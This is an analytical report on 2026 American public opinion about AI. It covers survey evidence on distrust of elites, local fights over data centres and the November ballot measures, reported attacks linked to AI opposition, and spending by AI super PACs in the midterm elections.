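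Pollsters have mostly asked about officials, companies and political parties. None of the questions below is about whether AI executives care what ordinary people think. Baldassare and colleagues' PPIC survey of California used a version of the old Michigan statement about officials. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the government and companies to handle AI. NBC News (2026) asked voters about the parties and the political system in general, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports AP-NORC poll results on trust in the parties.

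| Question | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do most elected officials care what people like you think? | California adults, October 2025 | About 80% no | Baldassare and colleagues |
| How much say do you have in how AI is developed and regulated? | US adults, May 2026 | 78% little or none | Verasight |
| How confident are you in the government to regulate AI effectively? | US adults, February 2026 | 67% not too much or not at all | Pew Research Center |
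| How confident are you in companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | US adults, February 2026 | 59% not too much or not at all | Pew Research Center |
| Are the economic and political systems stacked against people like you? | US voters, February–March 2026 | 59% yes | NBC News |
| Is Big Tech or big government the greater threat? | US voters, June 2026 | 52% Big Tech, 47% big government | Fox News |
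| Which party do you trust on AI? | US adults, September 2026 | About 40% neither | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Which party would do a better job on AI? | US voters, February–March 2026 | 33% neither would be good | NBC News |

Feeling ignored is much more common than opposing AI. 78% of adults feel they have little or no say, but only 37% disagreed in Verasight's May polling that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If both results hold for the whole country, at least 41% of adults (78 minus 37) feel they have little or no say but don't reject AI on balance. So feeling ignored is not enough to turn someone against AI.

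Feeling ignored doesn't make people feel completely powerless. About eight in ten Californians agreed with each of two statements, that voting gives people like them a say in what the government does and that officials don't care what they think. At least about six in ten must have held both views. They may think that politicians ignore them between elections but have to count their votes.

Distrust of both parties is unusually high on AI. In the NBC poll, 33% thought neither party would do a good job on AI, compared with 9% to 17% on the other seven issues, which included the economy, crime and healthcare. This could reflect contempt for the parties, or it could mean that few voters know where the parties stand on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so nearly everyone picked a side when pressed. Only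 about half of people who identify with a party told AP-NORC that their own side was better equipped to deal with AI.

Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI in her work, told the Associated Press that politicians in Washington did little for anyone but themselves. She said that until they acted on AI, her answer would be "You're all just sitting there." Her complaint is about inaction, so a more sympathetic speech would not address it.

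Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 52% of voters in the NBC poll viewed the Democratic Party negatively and 51% the Republican Party, compared with 46% for AI. A voter who distrusts nearly every institution will probably distrust the people in charge of AI before hearing from them.

### Resentment and lost status

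The political scientist Katherine Cramer spent several years, starting in 2007, listening to groups that met regularly in places such as diners and petrol stations across Wisconsin. In *The Politics of Resentment* (2016), she describes a widespread belief in rural communities that the cities held the power, took more than their share of public money and looked down on country people. Her comparison of public spending gave little support to the complaint about money, but the belief still shaped people's politics. Many resented public employees, including local teachers, and backed Governor Scott Walker when he curbed their unions and made them pay more towards their benefits.

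Cramer's work makes it plausible that feeling ignored can turn into political anger, even when the grievance is partly mistaken. It also suggests that the anger may fall on people with little power, such as village schoolteachers, who had no control over where the state spent its money. Rural resentment had built up over many years. If people's feelings about AI developers are part of a similarly old resentment, one dismissive interview probably adds very little to it.

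Using surveys from 20 developed democracies, Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) found that people who felt they had lower social status, meaning where they think they stand in society, were more likely to support the populist right. They also found that in many of these countries, the status of men without degrees had fallen since 1987 relative to other people's.

Jacobs (2026) draws on Gidron and Hall to argue in *What is Work For?* that workers can feel they have lost status even if they keep their pay or the government compensates them. This could explain why workers who lose out to automation often support right-wing populists who do not offer more generous welfare.

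Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He grouped those with jobs by what they valued most about their work. A third chose its purpose or interest, 26% its pay and benefits, 23% the people they worked with and 17% its status. Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects overall. But among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, the belief that politics is "rigged" increased more steeply in the other three groups.

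That result supports the idea that AI threatens more than people's wages, but it only partly supports Gidron and Hall's theory, because people who valued purpose or companionship reacted in much the same way as those who valued status. Jacobs also surveyed people only once, so those who already thought politics was rigged may have expected the worst from AI. He works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

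### Does the feeling come first?

The feeling of being shut out hardly grew while concern about AI jumped. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, 57% of voters told NBC that the system was stacked against people like them. By March 2026 the figure was 59%, a change well within the margin of error. It had also been 59% in April 1992.

A belief that steady can't have caused the jump on its own, but it could have made people more suspicious when ChatGPT appeared. On that view, ChatGPT triggered the concern and the old belief made it stronger.

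Age differences are evidence against the idea that feeling ignored is the main cause of concern about AI. Baldassare and colleagues found that older Californians were less likely than younger ones to say that officials don't care what they think. If that feeling were the main cause, older people should be the least concerned about AI, but in Pew's national surveys they are the most concerned. Comparing age groups can mislead, and the PPIC survey would allow a better test. The same employed Californians answered questions about officials and about losing work to AI, so anyone with the data could check whether those who feel ignored are also more worried.

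The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs that offers better evidence about cause. Among more than 37,000 people surveyed in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged. The researchers then ran two experiments in Britain and the United States, in which participants read scenarios where AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions.

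In these experiments, reading about job losses was enough to lower participants' trust in democratic institutions, even though nobody had dismissed their fears. Some people may therefore conclude that those in charge have failed them without any leader having said anything contemptuous. The indifference argument would then have cause and effect partly reversed. But trusting democratic institutions is not quite the same as believing that leaders care, and the experiments don't rule out that feeling ignored also turns people against AI.

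The same experiments cast doubt on the last step of the process. Participants who read about AI replacing workers were less willing to engage politically with AI, while Sun's account suggests they would resist more. Both could be true if people give up on ordinary politics and turn to more direct action, but the experiments did not test that.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how people respond to what leaders say. The study, run in late 2024, randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read a statement from a fictional politician or, in a control group, no statement. One version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation, another predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a third was balanced.

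Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The cheerful statement lowered that share by 2.6 points, while the gloomy one raised it by 6.7. The cheerful politician seems to have reassured a few readers, whereas he should have increased the demand for action if a leader's failure to acknowledge people's fears provoked them. This is only a weak test of how people react to being dismissed, because he never mocked anyone for worrying. The gloomy statement's effect is also hard to interpret, because that politician both frightened readers and offered to help them.

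Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign petitions about AI. Reading either the cheerful or the balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

### Experiments that give people a say

Researchers have tested the effect of consulting people in settings outside AI. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and let some of them comment on the target before the experimenter set it. Others could comment only when it was too late to affect the target, and the rest could not comment at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the process was fairest, but those who commented too late still thought it was fairer than did those who could not comment.

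*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several ways for groups to make decisions with AI's help. Participants' willingness to accept a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and they could see how the group had reached it. Some wanted a sentence or two explaining why a proposal had failed. The study examined acceptance of these decisions rather than acceptance of AI itself.

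These results suggest that being heard can make people more willing to accept an outcome they dislike. The stakes were low, though, and a student given an unwelcome target loses much less than an illustrator who can no longer pay her rent. Consultation can also strengthen opposition, as it did in the small groups recruited for Britain's *GM Nation?* debate.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is material threat, meaning that people oppose AI because they expect to lose money or work. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models doing their most frequent core task. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, though not for ordinary redistribution, and they did so without any insult from an executive. Practical costs also come to mind first when people imagine a data centre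 nearby. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% mentioned higher energy or water prices. Material threat is a less convincing explanation for people who say that AI is good for them but bad for society.

People may also take their views from party leaders. Until recently there were few partisan signals to follow, which *How new issues become polarized* gives as one reason early AI policy won support from legislators in both parties. Voters have sometimes ignored the signals that did exist. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 supporters of both parties overwhelmingly opposed blocking state AI laws, although Trump supported doing so.

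Party loyalty now appears to matter more. Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly stayed at 59% from 2024 to 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Trump's closeness to the industry is a better explanation for these opposite movements than dismissive remarks by executives, which supporters of both parties could hear.

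Party loyalty and distrust of elites can also affect each other. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison describes three experiments in which people followed their party less when they learned that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position. If AI companies pay for a party's support, its voters could become less likely to follow its position on AI when they learn about the money.

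The third rival explanation is distrust of technology firms that predates the AI boom. In a 2019 Fox News poll, 58% of voters called big government the greater threat and 35% said Big Tech. By June 2026, Big Tech was ahead. Two polls seven years apart can't show how much of that change came before ChatGPT. Other long-standing attitudes matter too. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern about AI was associated with general trust in science and with whether people favour caution or unrestricted innovation.

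More than one of these explanations is probably right. Material threat has the best experimental support. Older distrust may help explain why so many people were ready to think badly of AI, and party loyalty why Democrats and Republicans have recently moved apart. Dismissal remains plausible but largely untested. Different findings would favour each explanation:

| Explanation | Finding that would favour it |
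|---|---|
| Dismissal by elites | People facing the same threat oppose AI more after a dismissive reply than after a serious one |
| Material threat | Opposition rises and falls with expected losses, however leaders reply |
| Party loyalty | Voters change their views after their party's leaders change theirs |
| Older distrust of technology firms | People's opinions of these firms before ChatGPT predict who opposes AI now |

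One experiment could separate the first two. Researchers would tell half the participants that AI is likely to replace many jobs like theirs, and the other half that it is unlikely to. Within each half, some would then read an executive who brushes off workers' fears and the rest would read one who takes them seriously. Suppose these shares then wanted strict limits on AI:

| | Serious reply | Dismissive reply |
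|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 30% | 33% |
| High threat | 40% | 60% |

In this invented example, dismissal raises opposition by 3 points when people feel safe and by 20 when they feel threatened, so fear leads to much more opposition when people are also dismissed. If the bottom row were 55% and 58% instead, dismissal would add 3 points in both cases, and the threat would account for nearly all of the increase in opposition. An experiment with about 1,100 people, divided equally among the four groups, would usually be large enough to detect a 17-point difference between the two effects.

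A third kind of reply would be worth adding, in which the executive gives workers a binding vote on how their company uses AI. A polite reply also acknowledges people, but only the vote gives them any power. If opposition fell only in the group with a vote, then people turn against AI because they have no say, and a more considerate tone would do little to win them back.

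## Data-centre disputes, protest and violence

Americans who dislike AI have little influence over the models themselves, but they can often block the construction of data centres. In 2026 opponents fought data centres at zoning hearings, in state legislatures and at the ballot box, and they won nearly all of the local votes. Most opponents say they object to the resources data centres use or to the effects on their area. Opinions about AI itself seem to matter less, though dislike of AI probably makes people less willing to put up with these drawbacks.

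### Why opponents choose data centres

People who live near a data centre bear many of its burdens, including noise, construction traffic and the loss of the field it replaced. The benefits go to shareholders and to AI users everywhere, who usually don't know which town's servers they are using.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. This gives people living near a data centre an advantage over AI users in organising, but it gives developers an even bigger one, so the theory can't predict who will win.

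Residents also have legal powers over buildings that they lack over software. An AI company doesn't need a town's permission to release a new model, but a data centre usually needs a zoning decision, environmental permits and a grid connection, and may also need a water contract or a tax break. Many of these decisions involve public hearings, and in some states voters elect the utility commissioners. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, says that voting against data centres gives people a tangible way to fight back.

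### How much of the opposition is about AI

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Opposition to data centres barely varied by age, race, education or income, or between cities and the countryside.

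In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country and somewhat more opposed them in their own community, ABC News reported. Some local opponents might therefore accept a data centre in someone else's town, but probably not many.

In April Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI. The shares total slightly more than 100% even without AI, so some people gave several reasons, and AI may have been one of them.

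In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of opponents gave water as a reason, compared with 18% in Gallup's, probably because Quinnipiac's respondents chose from a list. People will agree with a reason they would never have thought of themselves, so Gallup's figure is likely to be a better guide to how many people think of water unprompted.

Opposition to data centres can also grow without any change in what people think of AI, as it did among the people Annenberg interviewed twice in 2026. Some people like AI but oppose data centres. In the October poll, 42% called AI good for society and about 66% opposed new data centres. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must have held both views.

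Resource use can't fully explain the opposition, though. Gallup found that 52% of people who were not worried about the environment still opposed a local data centre. Fewer people object to a nuclear plant, which also takes up land, needs a great deal of water, and could have an accident far worse than anything likely to happen at a data centre. The difference may be that a nuclear plant produces electricity, which everyone needs, while a data centre uses it to make something that many people don't want.

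The drawbacks people complain about come from the data centre itself, but whether they seem acceptable depends partly on what it is for. An experiment could measure how much AI affects that judgement. Researchers would describe the same building, with the same demand for power and water, to everyone, but tell half that it would train AI models and the other half that it would store hospital records.

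### Project Blue

A dispute in Tucson, Arizona, shows how secrecy can add to these objections. The developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data-centre complex called Project Blue on 290 acres of county land south-east of the city. County officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they could not name the company that would use the complex. Most residents first heard of the plan in June 2025, when the county supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land. In July the local news site Arizona Luminaria reported that a 2023 county memo identified the company as Amazon Web Services.

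The developer, Beale, also wanted Tucson to annex the site so that it could use the city's water. Residents packed the public meetings, and in August the city council voted unanimously against the plan. Beale then continued Project Blue outside the city limits without city water, switching to a cooling system that needs much less water. In December, state regulators approved its agreement to buy electricity.

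Companies say they need confidentiality to protect their plans from competitors and to stop landowners raising prices. Residents still had good reason to feel that officials had made the important decisions without them, even though no AI executive had insulted anyone. Disputes like this one suggest that people resent having no say, but they provide little evidence that a dismissive tone causes the resentment. Local officials were also responsible for much of the secrecy, and critics of "elites" in AI rarely have them in mind.

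### Whether better terms would help

Offering residents money to accept a local project can reduce their support for it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store there, and 51% said yes. When the same people were asked whether they would accept it if every resident received a yearly payment, support fell to 25%. Raising the offer made almost no difference. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that some residents had been willing to accept the store as a civic duty, and that the payment made them see it as a business deal.

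Payments might do less damage in a dispute over a data centre. The Swiss had to store their nuclear waste somewhere, but few Americans feel a duty to house Amazon's servers, so the money has less goodwill to destroy. Companies have begun to offer financial terms, such as Microsoft's promise to subsidise utility rates. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* gives another reason to doubt that cheaper power would be enough.

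To find out which terms matter, researchers could ask residents to compare pairs of imaginary projects that vary at random in water use, effect on bills, number of permanent jobs and whether residents get a binding vote. Jobs are worth including because 55% of the people who told Gallup they favoured a local data centre mentioned them.

### Maine and New York

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide pause on large data centres. The bill would have stopped permits until November 2027 for any that used more than 20 megawatts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. She agreed the state should examine the effects of data centres but objected that the bill made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. Route Fifty's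 *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) quotes her as saying the project had "strong local support".

The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, replied that saving one project would put all of the state's electricity customers at risk. WTOP's *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026) reports that opponents of statewide pauses say towns are best placed to decide for themselves. The town of Jay is a good example for their side, because the bill would have overruled residents who wanted a data centre. But a data centre can also affect water and electricity in neighbouring towns, whose residents have no vote in the town that approves it.

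New York's legislature passed a one-year data-centre moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Both votes exceeded the 42 senators and 100 Assembly members needed to override a veto. Support in Maine had been well short of the level needed for an override. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the New York bill, which her office called complex, but on July 14 she issued an executive order with a similar effect.

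Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, while regulators write new rules. The biggest data centres had not yet come to the state, as Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to*, but the pause is more than a gesture because developers had plans to build there. By May they had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm. That is about a third of New York's record peak electricity demand. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so the capacity they will actually build in the state is probably much lower.

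Both states defined the data centres they wanted to stop by electricity use. New York's order would cover a 60-megawatt data centre whether it trained AI models or streamed films, and an AI company could still release any model in the state. These measures restrict AI only by making it harder to find places to run it.

### The November votes

*The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) cites a count of more than 500 local governments that had approved moratoria or bans on data centres before the midterms. On November 3, voters decided another 41 local measures and sided with limits on data centres in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). Some accounts, including Arria's, incorrectly say that voters passed 40 restrictions.

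| Measure | Number | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved | Ohio |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved | Ohio |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved | Illinois |
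| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Defeated | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning that would allow data centres | 4 | Defeated | Ohio |
| Approval of a particular site or agreement | 2 | Defeated | Nevada, Ohio |
| Review of large developments | 1 | Defeated | North Dakota |

The only exception is the last row, where voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a rule that would have required a review of certain developments, including data centres.

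These results come from a small part of the country. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, four of them in the town of Wilmington. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and votes tend to take place where opponents have already organised. Even so, the results are close to national polling. If a town's voters shared the views of Gallup's respondents, nearly three-quarters of those with an opinion would vote against a data centre. In Edgewater, Florida, 77% voted for a ban.

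Reporters have offered several explanations for the results. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting on these issues for years. Vote counts can't show which reason mattered most, but the wording of some measures is informative. In Grove City, Ohio, residents must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, or that uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day or 20 megawatts of power. The rule covers data centres, but it would apply equally to a factory that used as much water.

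### Whether construction simply moves

Critics say moratoria only move construction elsewhere, which is often true when a single town adopts one. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 500 local bans and moratoria cover little more than 1% of them. A developer who loses a vote in one Ohio township can look for land in a neighbouring one.

The objection gets weaker as restrictions spread. Data centres need large sites with a strong grid connection, and far fewer than 39,000 places have one. Gallup found that most people in every region opposed a local data centre, including 63% in the West, where opposition was lowest. Three newly elected governors have also promised statewide moratoria, which would be harder for developers to avoid than a township's restrictions.

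Heatmap, a news and research company that covers energy, counted at least 25 data-centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024, and Axios reported a record number of cancellations in early 2026. These counts don't show whether developers built less overall, because a company that cancels a project in Indiana may build the same capacity in Texas. To find out, researchers would have to track how much the developers built elsewhere, how long it took and what it cost. A defeated project may also return to the same site on different terms, as Project Blue did.

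Whether moving a data centre counts as failure also depends on why people opposed it. The move gives people who objected to the noise what they wanted, but those who wanted to slow AI down get very little, except perhaps a delay.

An Ohio township that pushes a data centre into the next county will avoid the noise, but its residents may still help to pay for it through their electricity bills, because power grids cross town and state lines. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, pays power stations to guarantee that they will be available. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9 billion of the $14.7 billion total for 2025–26 to data centres.

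### Protest

Most protest against data centres takes place indoors. Arria reports that thousands of people have gone to local government buildings to testify against them. Opponents also demonstrated outside a data-centre conference at a hotel in Austin, Texas, on September 2, 2026.

A much smaller movement wants to stop the development of advanced AI itself. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop. Police have arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office. These activists mostly fear that AI will kill everyone, so moving a data centre to another county would not reassure them. A farmer worried about his well and an activist worried about extinction could easily disagree about whether to accept a data centre that doesn't affect local water, although newspapers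 often describe both movements as parts of one backlash.

### The attacks of April 2026

A shooting in Indianapolis came just after a dispute over Metrobloks, a 13-acre data centre project planned for the historic Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. Mirror Indy reported that Ron Gibson, who represents the area on the City-County Council, supported the project despite opposition from his constituents. On March 4 he asked the city's development commission to postpone its vote. Five days later the Indianapolis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, changed its position and sided with the project's opponents. Good Morning America reported that the commission approved the project on April 1, leaving the final decision to the council.

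Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and had made no arrests by the next day. The evidence of a motive is the note, which doesn't mention AI. The neighbourhood group that opposed the project condemned the violence, according to the local public broadcaster, WFYI (2026). Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that disputes over data centres were common in the area but had never turned violent before. Gibson continued to support the project.

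Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. In a sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) states that it set fire to the top of a driveway gate at 3:37 a.m. and that nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. the same man allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene.

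They also found a three-part document. According to Villalobos, the first part said that the suspect had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The affidavit's description of the document does not mention data centres, electricity bills or lost jobs.

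Moreno-Gama faces federal charges that carry 5 to 20 years in prison for the fire and up to 10 more for possessing the device (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to a state charge of attempted murder. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said that he had publicly campaigned for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and acted because of "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (AM 920 The Answer, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026).

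Both accounts could be partly true, since a person in a mental health crisis can still have political beliefs. But the document is poor evidence of what most people fear, since far more Americans worry about jobs than about extinction. It also doesn't fit the idea that people turn on AI leaders who dismiss their fears, because Altman had long warned of extinction himself.

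## AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Only a few dozen communities voted directly on data centres on November 3, but candidates nationwide campaigned on them. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, reports that Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. In 2026, the group counted ads about AI or the industry's power in 136 races for Congress and governor. Democrats then won both chambers, though it is much harder to show that AI helped them win. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) put them at 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats by November 6, their biggest congressional victory in fifty years.

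### How candidates used the issue

Most of the ads in Tech Oversight's count linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. One in Nebraska attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta. Another in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout because an AI industry group had supported her. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself, or about insurers using it to deny health care.

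Tech Oversight puts the cost of these ads at about $60 million, while Newsweek says that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centres. The gap may come from ads about electricity bills that mention data centres only in passing. Tech Oversight says its total would be much higher if it included ads that blame Big Tech for high prices.

In an ad for Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown told voters that the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires to attract data centres. Brown was criticising both Husted's use of taxpayers' money and his loyalties. If the ad worked, nobody can tell which criticism persuaded voters, so it is poor evidence on whether accusing elites of indifference wins votes.

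Gina Hinojosa became the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship since 1990 after promising a moratorium on data centres and attacking Governor Greg Abbott's ties to Elon Musk. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro had welcomed data centres but later removed them from the state's fast-track approval process and called some of the companies "greedy". He also won, according to *US midterms delivered a blow to tech’s AI ambitions* (Marx, 2026).

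Republicans had a harder time because of the president. By August, opposition to data centres had changed the campaign so much that Donald Trump was publicly defending the industry, according to Levy's (2026) *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. Trump wrote that month that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it didn't pass. Nichols (2026) reported in *GOP's lost week* that a Senate vote on data centres and energy costs failed on September 30, as Republican senators prepared to go home and campaign.

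Many Democrats in Congress were less hostile to AI than these ads suggest, and they could attack data centres without saying what should happen to AI. In June a reporter for the news site NOTUS sorted 256 members by their public statements on AI and asked each one whether the label was right. Staff for several Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and the reporter's final count had a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

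### Two networks of AI money

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. It can't donate to a candidate's campaign, so it usually pays for separate advertising.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

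AI insiders paid for both sides of the argument over regulation. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to a split within the industry over what the future should look like. A voter who objected to "AI money" in general could easily have been objecting to a campaign for stricter AI laws.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores came second in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's figure.

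Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, with about half as much money as its opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network probably replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another. The result could still make other legislators hesitate to write a similar law if they expect it to draw millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

The industry then pulled back. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organisers who canvassed voters, attributes the retreat to fear that such support would hurt candidates. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

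### Judging the networks by their wins

A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups, reported that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the easy races from the close ones. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting losing candidates.

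White concludes that the AI groups, too, won the races that were never in doubt, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, found that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better. The tally suggests that being a Republican mattered more than which AI company's allies paid for the ads, though few voters may have known who paid.

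Industry spending was more successful in races where party mattered less. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs, $30.8 million of which supported winners. In Nebraska's Senate race, they spent almost $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn, and Ricketts kept his seat despite the ad about Meta. In Ohio, they spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

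### "Data Center Darline"

The AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham faced Annie Andrews, a Democrat. Andrews ran ads that called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as the president's puppet, who cared more about promoting his data centre than about reducing living costs.

Newsweek reports that Graham received $4.5 million in AI money and calls her the biggest recipient of donations from AI boosters. The money probably didn't go to her campaign, because super PACs can't donate to campaigns. Stan reports that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing her, nearly half of what the network spent on the general election. Andrews won in one of the biggest surprises of the night.

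Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, while winning the national vote by 1.5. If the state shifted as much as the country, Democrats would have needed a national lead of more than 16 points to win there. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* showed them ahead by 11, with Trump's approval at 39%. With that lead, Graham would still have won by about 5 points.

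So the national swing may not fully explain Graham's defeat, although the polling was four months old and the final Democratic margin could have been larger. Five points is also an ordinary difference between two candidates, and Andrews may have campaigned better than Graham.

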